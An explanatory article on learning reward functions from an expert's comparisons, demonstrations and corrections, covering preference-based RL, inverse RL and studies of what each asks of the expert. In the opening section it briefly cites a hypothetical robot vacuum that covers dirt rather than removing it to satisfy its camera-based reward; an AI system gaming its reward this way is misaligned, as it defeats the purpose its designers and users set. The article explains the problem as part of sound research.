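# Learning reward functions from an expert's comparisons, and what this asks of the expert

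## Learning what an expert wants without writing down a reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task through a person's judgements about which behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the machine can be in, and the machine searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. Preference-based methods replace the written rule with comparisons by an expert, the person whose judgement defines the goal, whether or not she could do the task herself. She watches two pieces of the machine's behaviour and picks the one she prefers. A learning algorithm uses many of these choices to estimate what she wants.

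Backflips suit this approach well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do one backflip after another and land upright each time. A reward for that would have to be a formula over joint angles and speeds that comes out high for a proper flip and low for every kind of flailing, and it is not obvious how to write one. Steering the leg through the movement by hand is not much easier, because its joints do not correspond to a person's. Yet almost anyone can look at two short videos and tell which is closer to a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, the robot could do it consistently. (The people answering were the paper's own authors, so this was an hour of unusually well-informed attention.)

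Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had met the same difficulty with swarms of small robots in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). A person can tell whether the whole swarm is doing well, but she can hardly put herself in the place of one robot, and usually nobody knows beforehand what each robot should do. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Zhang, Torabi and colleagues compare such an expert to a sports coach, whose feedback helps athletes more skilled than she is.

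Even a reward that someone can write down may cause problems. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no more dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt instead of removing it. The survey also gives the example of cancer treatment, where the patient's death should count as infinitely bad. The usual algorithms can't handle infinite rewards, so the designer has to choose a finite penalty, and any choice is arbitrary.

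### States, actions, runs and clips

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli wrote it as five parts, $(S, A, T, P_0, R)$. One of their test problems, balancing a simulated bicycle, shows what each symbol stands for.

- $S$ is the set of states. A state of the bicycle consists of four numbers: its lean, the angle of its handlebars, and how fast each of these is changing.
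- $A$ is the set of actions. The rider has five: push the handlebars one way or the other, shift weight to one side or the other, or do nothing.
- $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It depends only on the present state and action and not on how the bicycle got there, which is what "Markov" means.
- $P_0(s_0)$ is the starting-state distribution, the probability that an attempt begins in state $s_0$.
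- $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$. For the bicycle it is a penalty that grows with the lean, plus a fixed penalty for falling.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a run, also called a trajectory: a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ of states and actions. A whole run covers a full attempt at the task, which for the bicycle means 30,000 steps unless it falls over first. A clip is a much shorter piece of behaviour. Wilson and colleagues used bicycle clips of 300 steps, a few seconds of riding. (Other papers say "segment" or "snippet".) The sum of the rewards along a run is its return, and many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 so that they count for less. The value of a policy is then its average return:

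$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t)\right], \qquad s_0 \sim P_0, \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

Because the average is taken over starting states drawn from $P_0$, the same policy can be excellent or poor depending on where runs begin. A rider who holds an upright bicycle steady but cannot recover from a lean will score well if every run starts upright. The clips that the expert sees may start from different states, which Wilson and colleagues draw from a separate distribution chosen by the designer.

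In preference-based learning the learner never sees $R$, and the task must be set up carefully to keep it hidden. In the standard Hopper task, an attempt ends when the robot falls, and Christiano and colleagues found that such endings reveal something about the goal. They therefore made all attempts the same length, even if the robot fell. They also removed the benchmark's penalty for large motor torques, because torques are not visible in a video and an expert cannot use comparisons to teach a distinction they cannot see.

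### Two meanings of "demonstration"

In most of robotics, a demonstration is a run that the expert performs, such as driving a car or guiding a robot arm. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such runs. Akrour and his co-authors instead use the word for the robot's runs, which the expert ranks. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) uses "demonstration" and "trajectory" interchangeably. It is safer to call the expert's own runs "expert demonstrations" and the robot's "the learner's runs".

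One can read an expert's demonstration as a strong claim that this run is better than every other. But if the expert and the robot have different bodies, the robot may be unable to copy her. The learner's own runs are always feasible, because the robot has just performed them, but they may be worthless, and early on they tend to be. Akrour and colleagues observed in 2011 that policies drawn at random mostly behave in uninteresting ways, which makes them hard to rank.

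### Reward, utility or target policy

An expert's answer, such as "the left one", can be used to estimate three quite different things, and papers that look alike to the expert differ in which one they estimate.

Christiano and colleagues estimate a reward function with a neural network that assigns a number to each observation and action. The sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's total reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the estimated reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still treats a reward network of this type as the standard architecture.

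Akrour and his co-authors estimate a utility, a score for a whole run. They describe a run $\tau$ by a list of features $\psi(\tau)$ and score it with a weighted sum, $U(\tau) = w \cdot \psi(\tau)$. In *APRIL* each feature is the fraction of the run that the robot spent in one cluster of similar sensor and motor readings, so nobody has to tell the robot which features matter.

Any reward function yields a utility when summed along the run, but not every utility comes from a reward function. *Preference Transformer* (2023) gives the example of a Hopper robot that must turn over twice in each jump. Whether a moment in mid-air is good depends on how many rotations the robot has already made, and a reward based only on the present state can't take that count into account. The robot failed to learn the double backflip with such a reward, but succeeded after 300 comparisons with a model that included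 the history.

For Akrour's own methods, the distinction is less sharp than the terms suggest. If all runs have the same length, a weight on the time spent in a cluster works much like a reward for being there, and Wirth and colleagues (including Akrour) list the 2011 method under both headings. But Akrour and colleagues point out that a weight reflects how useful a cluster looks relative to the runs the expert has seen so far. The weight can rise early in training and fall later, which a statement of her goal should not do.

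The 2012 short-clip method infers neither of these. Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. They measure closeness step by step, as the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. Their benchmarks have rewards, but they use them only to grade the result.

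Suppose the expert's policy always steers round a post on the left. One clip passes the post cleanly on the right, and another goes left and scrapes it. The clean pass ranks higher under a reward for clearing posts, but the scrape may well rank higher under distance to the target policy. A learner that only approximates a target policy also has no measure by which to improve on it. With a reward function, it can look for behaviour the expert never thought of, which may turn out to be good or bad.

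### From a choice to a probability

People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a rule that turns a difference in quality into a probability of being picked. The most common rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. If clips A and B have total rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

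The right-hand side is the logistic curve. The probit model replaces it with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$, as if the expert perceived the difference in quality plus some bell-shaped noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R_A - R_B}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the three steps of clip A earn 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the three steps of clip B earn 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the totals are 2 and 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that the expert prefers A is then $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Probit gives 0.84 with $\sigma = 1$ and 0.72 with $\sigma = 1.7$. With a suitable $\sigma$, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.01, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of mathematical convenience.

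The input to the curve matters much more than the choice of curve. Christiano and colleagues apply the logistic to the difference in summed rewards, $R_A - R_B$. Wilson and colleagues apply the probit to B's distance from the target policy minus A's distance from it.

Learning uses the formula in reverse, starting from the expert's answers and finding rewards that make them probable. In the example, if the expert picks A, the estimate has a loss of $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If she picks B, the loss is about 1.31, and the algorithm adjusts the rewards to reduce it. The formula uses only the difference between the clips' total rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes nothing as long as the clips are equally long. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues shift their estimate to have a mean of zero.

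The reward in these formulas is whatever best explains the expert's answers, which may differ from the benchmark's own reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a small test with five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring clip can still look clumsy. The interface showed each clip's return above the animation, so the volunteers could see which clip had scored higher.

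### What a comparison asks of the expert

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, rank the requests a learner can make of an expert by how much expertise they demand. The most demanding is to assign a reward to every state, as ordinary reinforcement learning requires. Next is performing the task, for inverse reinforcement learning, and then correcting one of the learner's runs, which gives the expert an existing attempt to improve. The least demanding is to say which of two runs is better. As the requests get easier, the machine has to do more by itself. When it asks only for comparisons, it must both estimate the expert's utility and work out which run would be most informative to show her.

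The paper argues for this order but does not measure it. The order seems broadly right, and it fits what Christiano and colleagues noticed when they chose comparisons over scores. People found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how good a clip was.

Some comparisons are harder for the expert than others. According to Wirth and colleagues, comparing two single actions is hard because the expert has to foresee where each will lead. Comparing states is slightly easier, and comparing full runs is probably easiest, because the expert can see the outcome. Short clips fall somewhere in between. A method that makes comparing easier can also still require expertise elsewhere. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues objected that Wilson's method spares the expert long viewing only because someone has already supplied a good deal of knowledge about which starting states are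 interesting. They also say that the long runs in their own 2012 method make ranking errors more likely.

We can compare these methods by what the expert must know and by what each method assumes about starting states. The expert may have to put numbers on states, perform the task, foresee consequences or just recognise a good result. Wilson and colleagues need a simulator that they can set to any state, so that both clips begin at the same point, whereas the clips of Christiano and colleagues generally begin in different states.

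The last is how much of her time and attention the method uses, which the number of comparisons measures poorly. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments had, yet by their own estimate they needed less than ten times as much human time, because each clip lasted a second or two and their contractors answered in three to five seconds on average. For some of the early work, there is no human time to compare. In Wilson's experiments, a program that knew the target policy gave the answers.

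Attention is harder to record than time, but researchers can ask participants about it. In *CRED*'s (2026) user study, participants made six choices per task between pairs of robot trajectories. They then filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choices had been. The experimenters limited the study to three conditions to avoid tiring them.

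## When the expert can perform the task

An expert who can do the task herself can show the machine what she wants instead of judging its attempts. Replaying her movements exactly rarely works because conditions change. On a motorway, for instance, the traffic is different every time. Copying the action she took in each state works better but gives no guidance in states she never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour, so that the machine can work out what to do in new situations. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem and the first algorithms for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) added a guarantee on how well the machine performs.

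### From the expert's runs to a set of weights

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Their driving simulator has 15 features, which record the car's lane (or the side on which it has left the road) and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. Nobody knows the expert's weights $w$, but anyone can add up the features along her runs. For a policy $\pi$, the average discounted totals are

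$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right], \qquad \text{so that} \qquad J(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

If the learner's feature totals match the expert's, its return also matches hers, whatever the weights are. The algorithm works towards this match in rounds.

1. Average the feature totals over the expert's runs to estimate $\mu_E$.
2. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature totals.
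3. Find the weights, with $\lVert w \rVert \le 1$, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin: $\max_w \min_j \, w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu^{(j)})$.
4. If the margin is below a small number $\epsilon$, stop. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add it to the list and go back to step 3.

Suppose the first policy keeps hitting other cars and the expert never does. The new weights will penalise collisions, and the next policy may avoid them by driving on the verge. The weights then penalise driving on the verge, and the process repeats until no weights score the expert much higher than every policy on the list.

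At that point at least one policy on the list is nearly as good as the expert's under her true weights, but the algorithm can't identify which. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer look through the policies and choose one, or that the machine pick one at random, with suitable probabilities, before each run. So even when the expert can perform the task, someone may end up judging the learner's behaviour.

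One researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles, ranging from careful to hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of learning for each style, the researchers picked a policy by inspection, and the chosen policy reproduced the style every time. In the careful style, the driver and the policy both spent about 60% of the time in the right-hand lane. In the collision-seeking style, the learned weight on collisions was positive, and the policy collided slightly more than the driver did.

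Two minutes is far less than the theory requires. With $k$ features, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of expert runs is at least

$$m = \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For 15 features, 95% confidence and a shortfall of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 19,000 runs. That is a worst-case figure, but in the paper's grid-world experiments a few runs were enough to get close to the expert's performance.

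### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The learner can match the expert without knowing her reward, which is fortunate, because her runs usually don't determine it. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition with the rewards of all states written as a vector $R$. The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy and under action $a$. Her policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

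$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state if she follows her policy from there. The inequality means that no single departure from her policy would lead, on average, to a more valuable state.

An all-zero reward always satisfies this condition, because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. The rule is sensible, but it comes from the designer rather than the expert. It favours rewards that make her action clearly better than the next best one, and rewards that are small and are zero in most states.

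Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the same rewards shifted and rescaled. *Potential shaping* is also harmless, though less obviously. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so no action can change it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that potential shaping therefore always preserves the optimal policies.

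Amin and Singh also give an example of harmful ambiguity. An agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that square y is rewarding too and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. Both rewards fit everything the agent does in this maze. If someone moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only four, an agent that values y may go there instead, and a learner that had concluded only x was rewarding would fail to predict it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a learner doesn't need a unique reward if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity therefore matters much less for a robot that will do the same job in the same place than for one that will move elsewhere.

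Amin and Singh's remedy is to watch the agent in several environments. If the experimenter could arrange any environment, she could let the agent choose between staying in a given state for good and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches reveals what the given state is worth. This closely resembles asking for comparisons, except that the agent has to answer by acting optimally in a new environment each time. In the more realistic experiment, the experimenter could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With observations from a single maze, even the best choice of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 in the estimated rewards.

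### Demonstrations as noisy evidence

Real experts make mistakes, so later methods replace "her action is optimal" with "better actions are more likely". Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write $Q^*(s,a,R)$ for the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of her action, and the learner's resulting beliefs about the reward after $n$ observed actions, are

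$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}, \qquad P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R)\, \exp\left(\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the designer's confidence in the expert, and $P(R)$ is what the designer believed about rewards beforehand, for instance that most states have zero reward. The result is a posterior, which gives a probability for every candidate reward. If the machine must act while still uncertain, it minimises its expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward under this posterior.

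Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to whole runs. If $f_\tau$ is the list of feature totals along a run $\tau$, and actions have predictable results, then

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\tau}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{w \cdot f_{\tau'}}}.$$

With only two possible runs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. A demonstration therefore counts as one choice among all possible runs. The algorithm raises a feature's weight when the feature is more common in the expert's runs than in the runs the model predicts, and lowers it when the feature is less common, until the frequencies match.

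The two models can differ in the probabilities they give to equally good routes. Suppose a road forks, and one branch leads straight to the destination while the other forks again into two routes. If all three routes are equally good, Ramachandran and Amir's model gives the first a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, because it compares the actions at each fork separately. The model of Ziebart and colleagues gives each route a probability of one third.

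In both models, an expert with an all-zero reward would behave aimlessly, so that reward fits purposeful demonstrations badly, but some ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied closely related models and showed how to determine the reward up to an unknown constant, given the expert's behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds on the approach and relates it to the models economists use for consumer choice.

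Ziebart and colleagues tested their version on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a prediction of the fastest route. The gain is modest, but the drivers provided the demonstrations with no extra effort, since they were driving anyway.

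### What the expert and the designer must supply

The expert has to be good at the task, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is relative to her own performance, and a learner that matches a poor driver will also drive poorly. Noise models relax this requirement by allowing for occasional mistakes, but they still assume that she tends to act in ways that get her what she wants. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies only to runs that start the way hers did.

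The expert also needs a way to operate the machine. A car has a steering wheel and pedals, but a robot arm with many joints has no equally natural controls. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, point out that she would have to specify both the position of the hand and the posture of the whole arm at every moment, and keep the two consistent.

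The designer supplies the features. The taxi model described routes by 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns, so if a driver avoided a street because of a school, the model would have to attribute that choice to those features instead. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss in performance is limited when the features miss only a little of the true reward.

These methods usually also need a model of the dynamics. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a reinforcement learning problem in every round, and Ramachandran and Amir's needs optimal values for each reward it considers. Ziebart and colleagues could use a road map with more than 300,000 segments as their model, but no comparable model exists for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

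### Drivers who don't want to be driven their own way

Even a skilled expert with good controls may demonstrate something other than what she wants. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile track for 15 to 20 minutes. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four test tasks, each driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowing it, their own. Participants in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky steering and braking, so the researchers adjusted the controls and smoothed the recordings.

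Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. This is weak evidence by itself, since someone rating four styles on four tasks could easily prefer another style once by chance. The direction of the difference is stronger evidence. Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), although this p-value treats one person's ratings on different tasks as independent, so it probably overstates the evidence. The effect varied by task, and it reversed when a slowing car ahead forced a lane change. On that task, participants had on average driven more defensively than the style they preferred. One complained that the car left "more than I would have probably", although the participant had left that same gap when driving.

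On each task, 80 to 93% of the drivers chose the driving style they believed was closest to their own, yet 46 to 67% failed to identify their own style. They wanted a car that drove the way they thought they drove, but inverse reinforcement learning applied to their driving would have reproduced the way they actually drove.

A later survey of 352 people, reported by Inside Autonomous Vehicles, also suggested that cars should drive like less aggressive humans. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, respondents who trusted AI and self-driving cars instead wanted a car that matched their own driving. But respondents described their own driving, which Basu's participants were bad at judging. Basu and colleagues measured it, though with few participants, only four driving styles and a simulator that gave no sense of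 motion.

### Improving a run instead of performing one

Jain and colleagues' own method lies between demonstrating and comparing. The robot proposes a run, and the user only has to supply a somewhat better one. She can do this by watching simulated alternatives in the order the robot ranks them and clicking on the first that beats its top choice. Or she can take hold of the arm, which compensates for its own weight, and move one badly placed point of the path. If $\phi(y)$ lists the features of the proposed run and $\phi(\bar y)$ those of the improved one, the robot updates its weights by

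$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\bar y) - \phi(y).$$

When the user moves a knife's path away from a person, for example, the weight on keeping that distance goes up.

The expert can correct the robot without ever finding the best run. If each correction closes, on average, a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposed run and the best possible one, the robot's average shortfall after $T$ corrections is at most proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. Jain and colleagues stress that this bound shrinks at the same rate as with optimal demonstrations. But an expert who closes a tenth of the gap each time needs 100 times as many corrections for the same guarantee as one who closes all of it.

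Users needed to make few corrections. Five people unconnected with the project trained Baxter, a robot with many-jointed arms, on ten supermarket checkout tasks. They averaged about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes per task before they were satisfied. No group gave full demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how much time or effort corrections save by comparison. The method relies on detailed features, including whether each object is sharp, fragile or hot.

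A separate test shows why a robot shouldn't treat a correction as a demonstration. An expert had scored 1,300 runs, and the researchers measured how well each method ranked them, with 1 as a perfect score. Their method averaged 0.83, and hand-written rules averaged 0.57. A version of an earlier method that treated every correction as the best possible run averaged 0.46, because the corrections contradicted one another.

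Clicking on a better run is a comparison, and the users favoured it on the easier tasks. On the harder tasks, they more often chose to move the robot's arm. Choosing the least bad run doesn't help the robot much when every run on the list is bad.

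## When the expert compares the learner's whole runs

The users in Jain's study could improve a run because they could see where the robot's arm should go. With the robot swarms that Akrour and colleagues had in mind in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the expert can neither correct a run nor demonstrate one, and can only watch and say which behaviour is better. Abbeel and Ng's method also relies on a simulator and on features supplied by the designer, and swarms lack these too. A simulator is hard to provide because the computation it needs grows faster than the number of robots, and because manufacturing tolerances make small robots differ from each other. Without a simulator, the designer can't supply features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, since each robot has only its own sensor readings.

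### The loop

The method repeats four steps.

1. The robot performs a run with its current candidate policy.
2. The expert says whether this run is better or worse than the best one so far.
3. The learner fits a utility $U(\tau) = w \cdot \psi(\tau)$ that orders the runs as she did.
4. The learner searches on its own for a policy with a high estimated utility, which it shows her next.

The second step takes this form in APRIL, the 2012 successor. In the 2011 version, the expert had to place each new run in a ranking of all the earlier ones. After 39 runs, the ranking contains 741 ordered pairs, so 39 "calls to the expert" in the 2011 results amount to much more than 39 yes-or-no answers.

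Most of the learner's practice runs happen in the fourth step, where the expert doesn't see them. The 2011 robot's policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, which turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into two motor commands. The learner made random changes to the weights, tried seven variants at a time and continued from the best. In the maze experiment it did this for ten rounds between questions, or about 70 practice runs for every run the expert saw.

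### From a run to a list of fractions

To estimate utility, the learner needs a description $\psi(\tau)$ of each run, and the only raw material is the robot's log. At each time step the log holds ten numbers, one for each sensor and motor. Akrour and colleagues group similar readings into clusters as they arrive. The first reading starts a cluster. A later reading $x_h$ starts a new one if it differs from the centre $s_i$ of every existing cluster by more than $\varepsilon$ on at least one sensor or motor. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.45, which kept the number of clusters below 1,000. Each feature of a run of $H$ steps is then the fraction of time spent in one cluster:

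$$\psi_i(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of steps } h \text{ with } \lVert x_h - s_i \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon}{H}.$$

When a run leads to a new cluster, the learner adds a feature and sets it to zero for all earlier runs, because they never reached that cluster. A cluster might correspond to driving along a wall on the left, but the learner represents it only as a recurring pattern in ten numbers. The drawback is that a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the number of clusters grow exponentially with the number of independent ways the readings vary.

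The learner then looks for weights that give each preferred run a higher score than the run it beat. Many weights usually do, and a ranking support vector machine selects among them. If $\tau_i^+$ is the run the expert preferred in her $i$-th answer and $\tau_i^-$ the other one, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ F(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \psi(\tau_i^+) - w \cdot \psi(\tau_i^-) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

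Finding the smallest weights that keep a gap of 1 amounts to finding the widest gap possible with weights of a fixed length. The slack $\xi_i$ allows the gap for an answer to fall below 1, with a penalty set by $C$.

Suppose there are three clusters: driving in the open, driving along a wall and turning at an obstacle. Run A spends 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its time in them, and run B spends 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the expert prefers B and $C = 100$, as in APRIL, the weights are about −1.15, −0.38 and 1.54. Run B then scores 0.27 and run A −0.73. A third run that spends 0.2 of its time in the open and 0.8 turning would score 1.0, so the learner would predict that she prefers it to B. She may have preferred B for a different reason, in which case her next answer will correct the weights.

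### Why the learner scores behaviour instead of policy parameters

A few dozen answers are far too few to learn utility directly as a function of the 121 network weights, though this would be simpler because the weights are what the learner can change. The expert judges behaviour, which doesn't vary smoothly with the weights. A tiny change in the weights can make the robot turn left instead of right at the first obstacle, and everything after that is different. Two policies with almost the same weights can therefore deserve very different scores.

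The maze experiment tested this by giving a robot 2,000 steps to reach a target zone that a well-informed robot could reach in about 1,000. Its sensors had a range of only 6 cm, so all places away from the walls looked alike. A program played the expert, preferring runs that came closer to the target or reached it sooner. The robot reached the zone after showing the expert 39 runs, on average over 41 repetitions. The same kind of search needed 140 when it had no estimated utility to screen candidates and consulted the expert about every one. Search with a utility estimated from network weights needed no fewer runs than asking about every candidate.

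In a second task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. With the estimated utility, the expert had to be shown only roughly a tenth as many runs. Both experiments used a simulator for reproducibility, although the method is meant to avoid the need for one.

The drawback of scoring behaviour is that the learner cannot calculate which network weights would produce a given mixture of clusters, even if it has identified the mixture the expert would like. It has to try policies and measure what they do, which is why it needs the 70 practice runs.

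### Which run to show next

The fitted utility is a poor basis for choosing what to show the expert next. It gives zero weight to any cluster that no shown run has visited, so it gives the learner no reason to explore. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for visiting clusters that differed from those in earlier runs. The bonus grew after a run that beat the earlier ones and shrank after one that didn't. Novelty helps more in some tasks than in others. In a grid of 16 squares, searching for novelty alone found the best behaviour after about 20 shown runs, compared with about 30 for the full method, but in the maze it did worse than asking the expert about every candidate.

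In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues replaced the bonus with the *expected utility of selection*, a criterion from research on product recommendation (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*). This criterion measures how well off the expert would be if she could keep either the best run so far, $\tau^*$, or a new run, $\tau$, whichever is better.

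The learner doesn't know her weights, but her answers have narrowed them down to a set $W$, which contains every $w$ that agrees with all of them. If her true weights are $w$, the better run is worth $\max(w \cdot \psi(\tau),\, w \cdot \psi(\tau^*))$ to her. Averaging over $W$ gives

$$\mathrm{EUS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{w \in W}\big[\max(w \cdot \psi(\tau),\ w \cdot \psi(\tau^*))\big].$$

The new run divides $W$ into two parts. In $W^+$ are the weights under which it wins, and in $W^-$ those under which the old run stays ahead. Within each part it is clear which run she keeps, so the maximum disappears. And because utility is linear in $w$, the average utility over a part equals the utility under that part's average weights, $\bar w^+$ or $\bar w^-$. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the two parts, then

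$$\mathrm{EUS}(\tau) = p^+\, \bar w^+ \cdot \psi(\tau) + p^-\, \bar w^- \cdot \psi(\tau^*).$$

Suppose the best run so far is worth 0.5 under all the remaining weights. One candidate is certain to be worth 0.55, so its expected utility of selection is 0.55. Another is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1. Its average is 0.5, but the expert would keep the old run if the new one were worth 0.1, so its expected utility of selection is $(0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7$, and APRIL would show her this second candidate.

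This criterion measures how good a pair is as an offer, and a good offer is not obviously a good question. A question's value can be measured by the expected utility of the best option available to the learner after the answer. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) summarises a proof that the best offer is also the best question if the person answers without error. Any pair is worth at least as much as a question as it is as an offer, because the learner can always recommend the item she picks. Replacing each item in a pair with the best recommendation the learner would make if she picked that item gives a new pair, which is worth at least as much as an offer as the original was as a question. So no pair can be a better question than the best offer. The result applies only to the next question, but it saves a great deal of computation, because the learner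 no longer has to work out the best policy for each possible answer to each possible question.

### The approximation in APRIL

Even so, the learner can't compute $\bar w^+$ and $p^+$ exactly when there are hundreds of clusters. Akrour and colleagues make two substitutions. In place of $\bar w^+$ they use $w^+$, the support vector machine's solution after adding the hypothetical answer "the new run is better". For $\bar w^-$ they add the opposite answer and obtain $w^-$. These solutions lie near the centre of the largest ball that fits inside each part, which is often close to its average. The probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ give way to $1/F(w^+)$ and $1/F(w^-)$. If a hypothetical answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, the machine needs large weights or a lot of slack, $F$ is high, and that answer counts for little. The score of a policy $\pi$ is the average over its runs:

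$$\mathrm{AEUS}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\frac{w^+ \cdot \psi(\tau)}{F(w^+)} + \frac{w^- \cdot \psi(\tau^*)}{F(w^-)}\right].$$

The separate novelty bonus is now unnecessary. If a candidate run visits a new cluster and the expert answers that the new run is better, that cluster gets a positive weight in $w^+$, and the run gets credit for visiting it.

The substitutes for the probabilities don't add up to 1, so the score can help rank candidates but doesn't estimate their utility. It also lacks the guarantees of the exact criterion. Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on 1,000 random points with a random target utility, in spaces of 10 to 100 dimensions. Over 101 repetitions, it found good points about as quickly as an estimate of the exact criterion from 10,000 sampled weights. As the dimension rose, the approximation became less accurate and choosing points at random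 did relatively better. This is a little worrying for robots, which can easily have more than 100 clusters.

### Comparing each run with the remembered best

In APRIL, the expert compares each new run with the best run so far, which she has already seen. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag keep this arrangement in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013) and write that it halves the burden on the expert. If she remembers the best run, she watches only 16 runs to make 15 comparisons, instead of the 30 she would watch if both runs in every pair were new. The learner also has to search for only one policy at a time instead of a pair.

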